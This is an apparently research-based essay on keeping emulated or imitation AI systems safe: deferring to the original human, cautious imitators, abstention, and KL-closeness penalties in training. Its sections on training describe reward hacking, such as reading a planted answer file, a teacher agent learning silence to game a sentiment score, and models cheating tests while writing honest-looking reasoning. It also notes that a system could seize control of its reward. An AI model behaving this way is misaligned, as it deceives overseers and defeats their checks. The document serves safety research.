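The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception in research on people when the study is valuable enough and no honest design would work, as long as the researchers don't expect the study to cause pain or severe distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. A deceived emulation might never get an explanation, because the developer could stop it at the end of its shift and start another copy. The deception is also probably unnecessary, since most of Alice's tasks would be the same if her emulation knew what it was.

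The best argument for keeping an emulation ignorant of what it is is that the truth may be cruel. Alice's emulation would learn that the husband it remembers is married to the living Alice, and that it can never go home. For a copy that exists for one morning, ignorance might be kinder. Alice could also consent in advance to the deception of her copies, as people sometimes agree to take part in a study without knowing all its details. But the emulation has to live with what Alice agreed to, and unlike a human participant who becomes unhappy, it can't ask to leave an arrangement it doesn't know about.

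Deception is also a safety problem. If the emulation discovers that its developer has lied about its surroundings, it has reason to doubt everything else the developer has told it, including messages that supposedly come from the living Alice. Her record shows how she treats honest colleagues, but it probably contains very little about how she treats people who have deceived her about her whole life.

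### Originals who accept the truth in advance

The alternative is to tell the emulation the truth and to choose an original who can accept it. Alice could spend some months imagining what it would be like to wake up as an emulation. She could write a letter for her copies to read first, and agree on terms with the developer for them, such as a right to stop work and a right to talk to her. Her emulation would then remember having chosen this. It would still be in a situation no human has faced, but the fact most likely to upset it would not come as a surprise.

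We can't be sure that people predict their own reactions well. The genetic test for Huntington's disease, a fatal and incurable brain disorder, offers a partial parallel. In several surveys before the test was available, a majority of people at risk said they would take it, but most of them did not when it arrived. Those who went ahead usually had counselling first, and they mostly coped. Almqvist and colleagues (1999) collected reports on 4,527 people who had taken the test and found that 44 of them, or about 1 percent, had afterwards killed themselves, attempted suicide or been hospitalised for psychiatric reasons. This suggests that volunteers who have prepared can bear very unwelcome facts about themselves, but also that an early "yes" is a poor guide to what people will later decide. People at risk could change their minds until the moment of the test, whereas an emulation can only do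 so after it already exists.

Selecting people who would accept being copied also risks selecting some for the wrong reasons. Some would accept because they are calm about questions of identity. Others would like the idea of a thousand copies of themselves with influence over an important laboratory, and their copies might be the ones a developer should least want. An interview may not distinguish the two groups, so the developer would have to check candidates' records for how they behaved when they had power over others.

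A cautious first trial could be short. The living Alice would write down how she expected her emulation to react. The developer would then start one emulation, tell it the truth, and let it talk to her for an hour. If it reacted very differently from what she expected, the developer would learn this before relying on it for research, though the trial might harm the emulation.

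## Consulting the original when a situation is unfamiliar

An emulation that knows it is an emulation can defer to the living Alice, handing decisions back to her much as she turns to her colleagues. The hard part is knowing when to defer. An emulation that defers too rarely acts alone in situations its record doesn't cover, and if it defers too often, Alice might as well do the work herself.

A good emulation will share Alice's habit of asking when she is unsure, but this helps only partly. Alice feels sure about many things that her record leaves out, and on these the emulation may copy her confidence while lacking her knowledge. It needs some other signal that a situation is unfamiliar.

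### An imitator that acts only where its models agree

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that compares many models of its demonstrator, Alice. Each model π is a complete guess at Alice's policy, and gives action a the probability π(a | h) after history h. The models have weights that add up to 1. At every step the imitator does four things.

1. It updates the weights. The new weight of a model is proportional to its initial weight times the probabilities it gave to the actions Alice chose. Only her own choices count, so the imitator never treats its own behaviour as evidence about her.
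2. It ranks the models by weight and retains each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The developer sets α, and a smaller α retains more models.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any retained model assigns: p(a) = min π(a | h).
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, θ = 1 − Σ p(a), the imitator calls Alice and she chooses the action.

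Suppose an experiment produced a suspiciously good result, and Alice can rerun it or report it. Two models remain and α is 0.01, so the imitator keeps both.

| | Weight | Rerun | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The imitator reruns the experiment with probability 0.6, reports the result with probability 0.1, and calls Alice with probability 0.3. If she answers the call by rerunning the experiment, the weights become 0.78 and 0.22, since 0.7 × 0.9 is 0.63 and 0.3 × 0.6 is 0.18. If she answers by reporting the result, they become 0.37 and 0.63.

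The imitator calls Alice when the models disagree, not merely because her behaviour is random. If both models gave each action a probability of 0.5, the lowest probabilities would add up to 1 and the imitator would never call, even though it couldn't predict what she would do. A single retained model can also stop the imitator from taking an action by giving it probability zero. If one did this for a third option, deleting the raw data, only Alice could choose it.

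Suppose Model 1 is exactly right. Alice would report the result with probability 0.1, and with the imitator in charge the chance of a report is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.13. As long as the imitator retains the true model, the lowest probability that any retained model gives an action can't exceed Alice's, so the total chance of any action is at most (1 + θ) times hers.

### From single actions to whole runs

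These factors multiply over a run. If the calling probabilities never add up to more than Q, no event can become more than e^Q times as likely as if Alice had acted throughout. For Q = 5, a one-in-a-billion event could have a probability of at most about 150 in a billion. This bound is reassuring only if calls are few, so much of the mathematics concerns how quickly they become rare.

Let w be the initial weight of the true model, |A| the number of possible actions, and s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12). Cohen and colleagues proved five results:

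- The expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is at most s. Calls may never stop altogether, but they must become rarer.
- The imitator retains the true model throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- If it does, the probabilities with which it picks its own actions converge to Alice's.
- Under the same condition, the KL divergence between a run with the imitator and a run with Alice, a measure of how easily one could tell them apart, grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps. The divergence per step therefore shrinks to zero.
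- Events that would be very unlikely with Alice acting stay unlikely. If an event within the first t steps has probability p under Alice, the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model is retained is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³

The denominator grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the ceiling falls towards zero too. The fifth result matters most for safety because, unlike earlier guarantees for imitators, it doesn't assume a limit on how bad the event could be. Cohen and colleagues point out that people keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1 percent, and that if a demonstrator never lets something happen, there may be an arbitrarily good reason.

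But the ceiling falls extremely slowly. In a favourable case with two actions, 1,000 steps, α = 0.05 and half of the initial weight on the true model, the formula gives a ceiling below 1 only for events whose probability under Alice is less than about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰. The proof shows that a safe imitator of this kind is possible in a world that never restarts, but it doesn't give developers a usable safety margin. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues later applied similar caution to the training of more capable systems.

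In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than the theorems guarantee. The demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients and recommends a restaurant to whichever client needs one that night. She decides which of four features the restaurant should have: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. She includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With twelve such probabilities, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her. A client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the set that client wants.

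With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator called the demonstrator an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, across 20 runs with different random seeds. No client quit in any run. A client needs a restaurant in about three of every eight steps, so the demonstrator handled roughly 4 percent of requests. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper bound on the sum of θ³ in this set-up is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

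The imitator was very cautious early on. At step 1,000 of one run, the retained models' probabilities for one combination of features for the second client ranged from 1/9 to 4/9, so the imitator used 1/9 and put the difference toward the chance of consulting the demonstrator. The agency is also an easy case, because the models differ in only twelve numbers and one of the models is exactly right.

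### What the guarantee needs

No developer will have an exactly right model of Alice. Cohen and colleagues suggest using every program that runs within a certain time limit as a candidate model. That works in theory, but a real developer would have a handful of large networks trained on the same record. If those networks all make the same wrong predictions about Alice, the imitator won't detect any disagreement and won't consult her. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some mismatch is inevitable. They think the imitator would plausibly still keep bad events rare if its best approximation of the demonstrator did, but they haven't proved it.

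The developer also has to set α a few orders of magnitude below w without knowing w. The developer can make this easier by updating the weights on Alice's existing record before the emulation starts work. If each of 20 recorded decisions halves the combined weight of the wrong models, the odds in favour of the true model rise about a million-fold.

Even if the true model is among the candidates, ruling out the wrong ones can take many calls to the original. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that presented this imitator, Paul Christiano described a worst case with N models, one of them right, and N dangerous decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, all but one of the models predict the right action, and the remaining one predicts that this action would be catastrophic. The imitator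 can't identify the first kind of decision in advance, so it has to call every time. The number of calls could therefore grow in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought that w for a model of a human might be below 1 in 2 to the power of 10¹⁴.

Cohen accepted the mathematics but thought the situation preposterous as a picture of the real world. Most wrong models are wrong about ordinary things, so each early observation should eliminate at least half of the leading ones, and the number of calls would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Eventually the leading models could all predict the demonstrator correctly, and the wrong ones would err deliberately at chosen moments. From then on, the important number is the weight of these treacherous models relative to the true one.

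Another participant sketched a better rule for a demonstrator who has two options and always acts the same way in the same situation. Let ε be the total weight of the treacherous models and δ that of the true one. The imitator acts if the models favoring one option outweigh those favoring the other by more than ε, or if all remaining models agree. Otherwise it calls the demonstrator. This takes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ calls, or about 110 if ε is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1 in 100,000. Christiano accepted the argument but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean far more calls than any human could answer.

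Alice's time limits how often her emulation can call her. At a speed-up of 1,000, its 500 decisions a day become 500,000. If each call takes her ten minutes, she can answer 48 in an eight-hour day, so the emulation can call about only one decision in roughly 10,000, and she has no time left to review anything else. Grouping the calls would make them easier to answer, because Alice would have to read up on the case only once per group. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Hoque and colleagues (2021), whose imitator starts to call when its estimated error rises above one threshold and keeps calling until the error falls below a lower one. This took more calls in total but interrupted the human less often.

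Waiting for the original to answer also has to be safe. An emulation working on a proof can usually stop safely, but one that stops halfway through moving a laboratory's data to new servers may leave the data unusable until morning. Christiano raised a larger version of this worry, that many well-behaved systems might all stop and wait at the same moment.

The last two bounds on whole runs hold only if nobody treats an action differently according to who chose it. This condition would fail if, for example, colleagues answered Alice promptly but let her emulation's messages wait.

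None of these results protects against a failure by the original. If Alice would falsify a result under pressure, even a perfect deferral system will pass the decision to someone who would falsify the result. The system will also tend to consult her about unusual cases, where she has the least experience. She still has advantages over the emulation in those cases, because she can sleep on the decision and discuss it with people who aren't copies of her.

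### Judging by similarity

An agent needs some source of help if its mistakes can be permanent. Plaut illustrates this with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to none. The agent can't safely learn which is which by trying one, because a wrong choice can't be undone, but a mentor who already knows can show it.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the weighted models with a measure of similarity. They assume that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in situation x, and π(x) the mentor's action there. For any other situation x′, the assumption is

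|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a fixed number. If L is 0.01 and the nearest case in which Alice gave advice is 2 units away, copying that advice adds at most 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

This assumption isn't enough in the worst case, where any agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. But the researchers found an algorithm that does much better if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. As the run gets longer, both the algorithm's total added risk and the rate at which it asks fall towards zero.

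Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also do useful work, in a world that never restarts. The agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor goes to zero as the run gets longer, but slowly if situations differ in many ways. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the upper bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the bound on the average therefore requires a run 2^(2n+2) times as long, which is 16 times for one number and about four million times for ten. Describing Alice's situations would surely take more than ten numbers.

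The algorithm also has to measure similarity accurately, which Plaut calls unrealistic. He gives the example of two X-rays, one showing a spot 3 millimetres wide and the other a spot of 3.1 millimetres. These are normally almost the same case, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure would have to treat them as very different. Similarly, in Alice's work, a request from someone with permission may differ by only one word from the same request from someone without it.

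When no mentor is available, as when Alice is asleep, an agent can fall back on doing nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2026), whose result Plaut summarises, give a rule for this. The agent always abstains in situations far from the most familiar one, and acts in closer ones unless it has evidence that acting there is harmful. The limit on what counts as close is wider for longer runs. The proof assumes that the payoff from acting changes gradually as situations become less familiar, and that each situation arises independently of the last. The second assumption fails for a researcher, because each situation depends heavily on what the researcher did before.

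### Detectors that noticed too late

All of these methods depend on recognising an unfamiliar situation, which is harder in practice. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this with the CoinRun agent, which had learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of to the coin. They let it ask a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, what to do next. They tried seven ways of deciding when to ask, on 1,000 levels each. Five used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. The other two applied an established anomaly detector, one to the screen image and the other to the agent's internal representation of it.

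All seven methods improved the agent's results. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the five methods based on uncertainty and did about as well as the two with the anomaly detector. The agent was rarely uncertain when it passed the misplaced coin. It asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall when using the uncertainty methods, after it had missed the coin.

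To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems to decide when to ask, this time directly on the altered levels, which a developer normally couldn't do. The one that used the screen image asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that used the agent's internal representation asked 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay, so the agent apparently didn't represent the coin at all.

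A detector that looks only inside an emulation can miss unfamiliar situations. If Alice's emulation has never learned to register who owns a dataset, it won't become less confident when the owner changes. To catch that change, a detector has to look at the request itself.

Plaut reports a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which the mentor, once asked, plays the rest of the level. Two simple methods did best. One asks when the probability of the agent's most likely action falls below a threshold. The other, which Trinh and colleagues had used as a baseline, asks with a fixed probability at every step. The established detectors, including a group of agents that ask when they disagree, did no better than chance.

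The fixed chance works because an agent that misses the coin spends longer on the level. If the agent has a 0.5 percent chance of asking for help at each step, it has a 22 percent chance of having asked within 50 steps and a 92 percent chance within 500. This effectively means asking for help after being stuck for a while. Plaut notes that this succeeds only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. A time limit would be a simple way to catch an emulation that has drifted into pointless work, but it would not stop one from leaking a file in its first minute.

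The failure of the group of agents matters for the imitator with many models because both rely on disagreement. Agents trained on levels where the coin always lies by the wall can all succeed by running to the wall, so they may well agree on the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if training fits two substantially different goals, it may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one in new situations. Another approach is to predict such errors. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts to forecast an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from its training. It uses more than 100 training procedures and tests the results of each in over 250 such environments.

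### Language models that can stop

If an emulation is built on a language model, another signal is the probability the model gives its own answer. Plaut, Khanh and Trinh (2025) tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated, so answers they gave 80 percent probability were right about 80 percent of the time. Models trained further for chat were not well calibrated, even the more capable ones. But in both groups, answers with higher probability were more often right, and this pattern was stronger in more capable models. A developer could therefore choose a threshold for consulting Alice by testing the emulation on cases where her choice is known, without assuming that answers given 80 percent probability are right 80 percent of the time.

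Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from a researcher's daily work. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models as agents on 144 simulated tasks, such as moving money or granting someone access to a house. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one version, the researchers told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm, needed more information, or didn't know enough to judge the consequences. Another language model scored the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

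| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety before and after | Helpfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89, 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.81 |

Across all 12 models, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03. When the researchers merely mentioned that quitting was possible, safety rose by 0.17. They attribute this smaller gain to the models' strong bias towards finishing the task.

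The small loss of helpfulness is less impressive given that most of the models scored only around 1 out of 3 to begin with. The benchmark consists of tasks designed to go wrong, so the results don't show how often a model would quit ordinary work. Plaut adds that the experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of a general reminder to be careful. All of the models are more than a year old.

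More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at declining to answer when it should. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models questions that had no good answer or lacked necessary information. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models 24 percent worse at declining, on average.

A prompt to quit also leaves the decision to the emulation. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty, and treats asking for help as something to train in, not as a way to catch such an agent later. An emulation that hasn't learned Alice's restraint may not have learned her willingness to ask for help either. In the imitator with many models, a formula outside any single model determines when to consult her, which is safer as long as at least one retained model has learned her restraint.

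### Rehearsing unusual cases in advance

A developer could also ask Alice about unusual cases before her emulation meets them, and add her choices to the record. She could then spend a week on a decision that she would otherwise have to make during an urgent call. If she chose badly, the developer would discover the flaw in her own judgment while there was still time to choose someone else to emulate.

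*Broadening the training set for alignment* similarly proposes training AI systems in general on decisions that are rare but important, such as whether to help a user copy the system out of its developer's control. It compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four, but may well fail on one with six, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is much further from its training examples. The remedy is to add examples along the dimensions that matter and also vary the irrelevant details. Alice, for example, might be offered control of a small computing cluster in one rehearsal and a whole data centre in another, with the names, deadlines and wording of the request changed each time.

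To choose which cases to rehearse, the developer could have several models of Alice work through a simulated version of the planned tasks, then ask her first about the cases on which they disagreed most. In experiments by Brown and colleagues (2018, 2020), which Cohen and colleagues review, an imitator could ask how the demonstrator would act in any of a limited set of situations, and it asked mainly about those where the most was at risk. This needed few answers and kept losses low, but it can't find cases on which all the models agree and are wrong, so somebody has to anticipate those.

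A rehearsal's main weakness is its lack of real stakes. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) asked one group of people whether they would press a button to divert an electric shock from five mice to a single mouse, and 66 percent said yes. Another group sat in front of what they believed was the real apparatus, and 84 percent pressed the button, though no mouse received a shock. People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas of this kind did not predict what they did at the apparatus. Alice might likewise turn down a data centre in a rehearsal but accept a real offer of one, or the other way round.

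People also behave differently when they know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots handled emergencies well when these came up the way they did in training. When the same emergencies came without warning, the pilots responded less appropriately, and their responses varied much more. Alice could agree in advance to unannounced drills, which would bring back some of the surprise, but she would then have reason to wonder whether any strange event at work was a drill.

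An emulation could learn the wrong lesson from rehearsals. If every case with great power at stake looks staged, the record fits an Alice who is careful about power, but also one who is careful only when she is being tested. *Broadening the training set for alignment* raises a related concern that training systems towards a conclusion about their own goals could backfire if they reason well. If the conclusion conflicts with the rest of their training, they might work out that it amounts to a lie.

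Near misses in Alice's real work would add evidence that rehearsals can't provide, because the stakes were real. Plaut lists learning from close calls as an open problem, since a close call and a disaster can look almost identical but end very differently. Alice could go through her ten years of notes, mark the days when she almost sent out a wrong result or almost deleted the only copy of something, and write down what stopped her. A learner that sees only her screen would find nothing unusual on most of those days.

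## Training an emulation for results while holding it close to the original

Rehearsals can only bring an emulation closer to what Alice would do. A developer will often want more, such as getting a result in a week when it would have taken her a year. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the emulation attempts many research problems, a program or another model gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

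Suppose an emulation of Alice is trained to find faults planted in a neural network, and its reward is the share it finds. If it can open a file that lists the faults, it can get the top score by reading them off. Alice wouldn't do that, but the reward doesn't depend on how the emulation found the faults. Enough training on results could therefore make the emulation lose the conduct that made Alice worth copying.

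Developers can add a closeness penalty to prevent this. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy)

Here the reference is the emulation before this training, KL measures how far the trained version has moved from it, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps a system near the kinds of answer on which the reward is reliable. Without the penalty, training may settle on a few answers that exploit the reward's errors.

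For a single choice, the best policy under this formula multiplies the reference's probability for each action by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If opening the file scores 1 point more than an honest attempt, its odds relative to that attempt rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, and of about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With the weaker penalty (β = 0.1), the policy would open the file about 2 percent of the time even if the odds under the reference were one in a million.

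### Measuring closeness

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy P from a reference Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log₂[P(a) / Q(a)]

where the sum runs over all possible actions a. Suppose the reference reruns a suspicious experiment with probability 0.9 and reports it with probability 0.1, and the trained emulation does each half the time. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or 0.74 bits. An emulation that always reported the result would be 3.3 bits away. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

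The KL divergence is the average evidence an observer watching the trained emulation would gain that it was acting and not the reference. This evidence adds up over a run of actions. If the emulation is certain to take an act that the reference takes once in a million times, that adds about 20 bits. If it might take an act that the reference never takes, the divergence is infinite. KL is attractive for safety mainly because it penalises very unlikely acts so heavily. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues show that a cap on total variation distance, which measures the largest difference in probability, works much worse. Under such a cap, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the person.

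Developers can't add up the divergence over every possible long answer, so they estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) warns that an unbiased estimate can still produce biased training updates, depending on how developers use it.

### Close to the copy, far from Alice

The reference is only a prediction of Alice, so an emulation can be close to it and still be far from her. Suppose she never deletes raw data, but her imitation does so once in 1,000 opportunities. The divergence of Alice from the imitation, which is the direction that ordinary imitation training reduces, is then only 0.0014 bits. If further training raises the deletion rate to one in 100, the emulation has moved just 0.02 bits from the imitation, but its divergence from Alice is infinite because her probability of deleting raw data is zero.

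A better imitation would assign less probability to deletion. But in a new situation, a careful learner can't rule out everything Alice would never do, because it has no evidence about how she acts there. Training on results can then select any action the learner hasn't ruled out.

### A near-optimal policy at a small price

Cohen and colleagues proved how easy this can be for an idealised imitator. The imitator treats every possible program as a candidate model of Alice and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. It is a standard model of very careful and open-minded prediction, though no computer could run it.

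Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let E be an event that a program can recognise and that has never happened before, either in Alice's record or at work. Let U be the trained goal and v any level of success below the best attainable, as judged by the imitator's own predictions of the world. The theorem, which they call "Little constraint in novel situations", states that once E happens, some policy does better than v while its divergence from the imitator, over the whole rest of the run, stays below

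Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(vξ) + d bits

The number ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The search for a good policy needs the product vξ as its target, and one can adjust v slightly to make that product easy to describe. The constant d covers the code for the search and is the same for every goal, event and length of run. The published theorem divides the sum by log 2. With natural logarithms, this gives a limit that is true but about twice as high as the one the proof establishes.

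The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take any program that models Alice, and build a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens. After E, the twin searches for a policy that beats v and follows it.
2. The twin is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original program's weight.
3. Until E happens, both programs predict exactly the same things, so nothing Alice does can change the ratio of their weights.
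4. When E happens, the twins together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of all the weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the goal-seeking policy gives it.
5. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is thus never more than Δ, and neither is its average, the divergence.

Suppose Δ is 2,000 bits, about the length of 250 characters of code, and the emulation takes a million actions after E. At 500 decisions a day and a speed-up of 1,000, that is two calendar days of work. The average divergence is at most 0.002 bits per action, about what it would be if the emulation chose one of two otherwise equally likely options 52.6 percent of the time. A developer who allowed 0.01 bits per action would allow 10,000 bits in total, enough for the switch five times over.

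The penalty for acting strangely needn't be spread evenly. After the emulation has acted strangely a few times, the imitator treats those acts as evidence about Alice and gives the twins more weight, so further strange acts incur smaller and smaller penalties. An emulation could also imitate her faithfully until E and use its whole allowance afterwards.

None of this makes plain imitation dangerous. An emulation that simply acted on the imitator's predictions might switch to the goal with a probability as low as 2^(−2,000), so in practice it never would. The danger comes from training that searches for such a switch because it increases reward. The theorem does not show whether real training would find the policy, or whether success at the goal would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues think it fairly plausible that a sufficiently capable system could permanently secure near-maximal reward only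 by taking control of the reward away from people.

### Why more data hardly helps

The limit on divergence doesn't depend directly on the length of Alice's record. A longer record can help only by using up the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. In a companion result, Cohen and colleagues showed that this happens extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

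The proof uses only the count of time steps. The arrival of step T is always unprecedented, and some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. So however long the record is, some unprecedented event with a short description still lies ahead. That event may be extremely far off, and no emulation will ever reach step 10^100. For an emulation's actual working life, the concern therefore rests on more ordinary firsts, which Cohen and colleagues compare to the new road conditions that self-driving cars keep encountering despite huge datasets.

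Training for results weakens the case for relying on situations the original could plausibly face. A reviewer who filters Alice's tasks looks for differences that would affect her choices, and she would save the millionth file just as she saved the one before. A trained emulation could still use that file as a cue to stop acting like her, and no filter could remove every such cue. The developer would have to keep the total divergence it allows small, and could hardly raise that limit as the record grew.

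### The teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent based on it wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's. After each student reply, another model rated how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The chat ended at 256 tokens.

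The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. It was either too weak to restrain an agent that had found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then built agents that could not exceed a set divergence from Mixtral over the whole chat. Three agents had a limit of 20 nats (29 bits) and four had a limit of 10 nats (14 bits), but one of the four learned too little and was discarded.

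The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing and get silence back, rather than to be kind or encouraging teachers, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. They used much of their 20 nats early on to establish the silence, after which Mixtral predicted more of it and continuing used few additional nats. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the chat. The agents with 10 nats had room for only a partial version of this. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one 89 percent of the time, and to the 10-nat one 85 percent of the time.

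A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something the reference does about once in 22,000 times. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitation but was more than 10 nats from the people being imitated. This is an informed guess, since nobody can measure the divergence from the people directly.

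They also doubled the length of the chats without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with a budget of 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a long run will look human.

The experiment supports the claim that training can steer an imitation into simple, unhuman behaviour for a mostly one-time penalty. It doesn't test the whole theorem, because no unprecedented event triggered the silence and the behaviour was simple for reasons unrelated to how well it earned reward. Mixtral is also far from an ideal predictor, so it remains unknown whether a neural network allows for anything like the twins that wait for a millionth file.

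### What other work adds

A closeness penalty often helps. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary learned reward, a model trained with the penalty did much better than one trained without it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) studies models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. A penalty for moving away from a safe reference was quite effective at preventing this, but it also made the models bad at learning an invented form of arithmetic, because it applies to any change, good or bad.

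Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a different weakness that remains even if the reference is perfect. Suppose the reward's error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t². An error above a million then has a probability of one in a trillion. Training that raises this probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average reward and moves the emulation about 0.0002 bits from the reference, even if the work gets no better. If extreme errors are much rarer than this and independent of the work's true quality, the penalty does lead to good outcomes. The two reward models they examined seemed to be of this milder kind. Limiting the size of the reward also solves this problem, but not the one in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, where the reward already lies between 0 and 1.

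Training on tasks with checkable answers now often omits the KL penalty, so it is no longer safe to assume, as Cohen and colleagues wrote, that all leading language models use one. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, mainly sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom compared training with and without the penalty. They gave four models very hard programming problems, described three ways to cheat the tests, and told the models not to use them. Each model learned to cheat at most of the penalty strengths tried (0, 0.005 and 0.02). At the highest strength, one model more often cheated while describing an honest attempt in its written reasoning. An emulation trained this way might keep notebooks that read like Alice's while no longer behaving like her.

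Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved more generally, in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, that if a checker accepts some wrong answers, no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the loss of right ones. This limit applies to a closeness penalty, because the penalty contains no information about which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues got around the limit by auditing some accepted answers and using the results to correct the training. For an emulation, the living Alice could do the audits, if she has the time.

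### A reference that withholds probability

Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this by changing the reference from the ordinary imitation to the cautious imitator that consults Alice when its models disagree.

That prevents an emulation from being close to the copy but far from the person. As long as the cautious reference retains the true model of Alice, it never gives an action a higher probability than the true model does, so an emulation is always at least as far from the reference as it is from her. An emulation within 10 bits of the reference is therefore within 10 bits of Alice. If she would never delete raw data, the reference also gives deletion a probability of zero, and no finite limit in bits allows the emulation any chance of deleting it. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as a move from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

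However, in a very unfamiliar situation the reference could assign zero probability to every action, making the penalty for each one infinite. The emulation must therefore be able to take no action and call Alice, which takes up her time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to rely on it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities.

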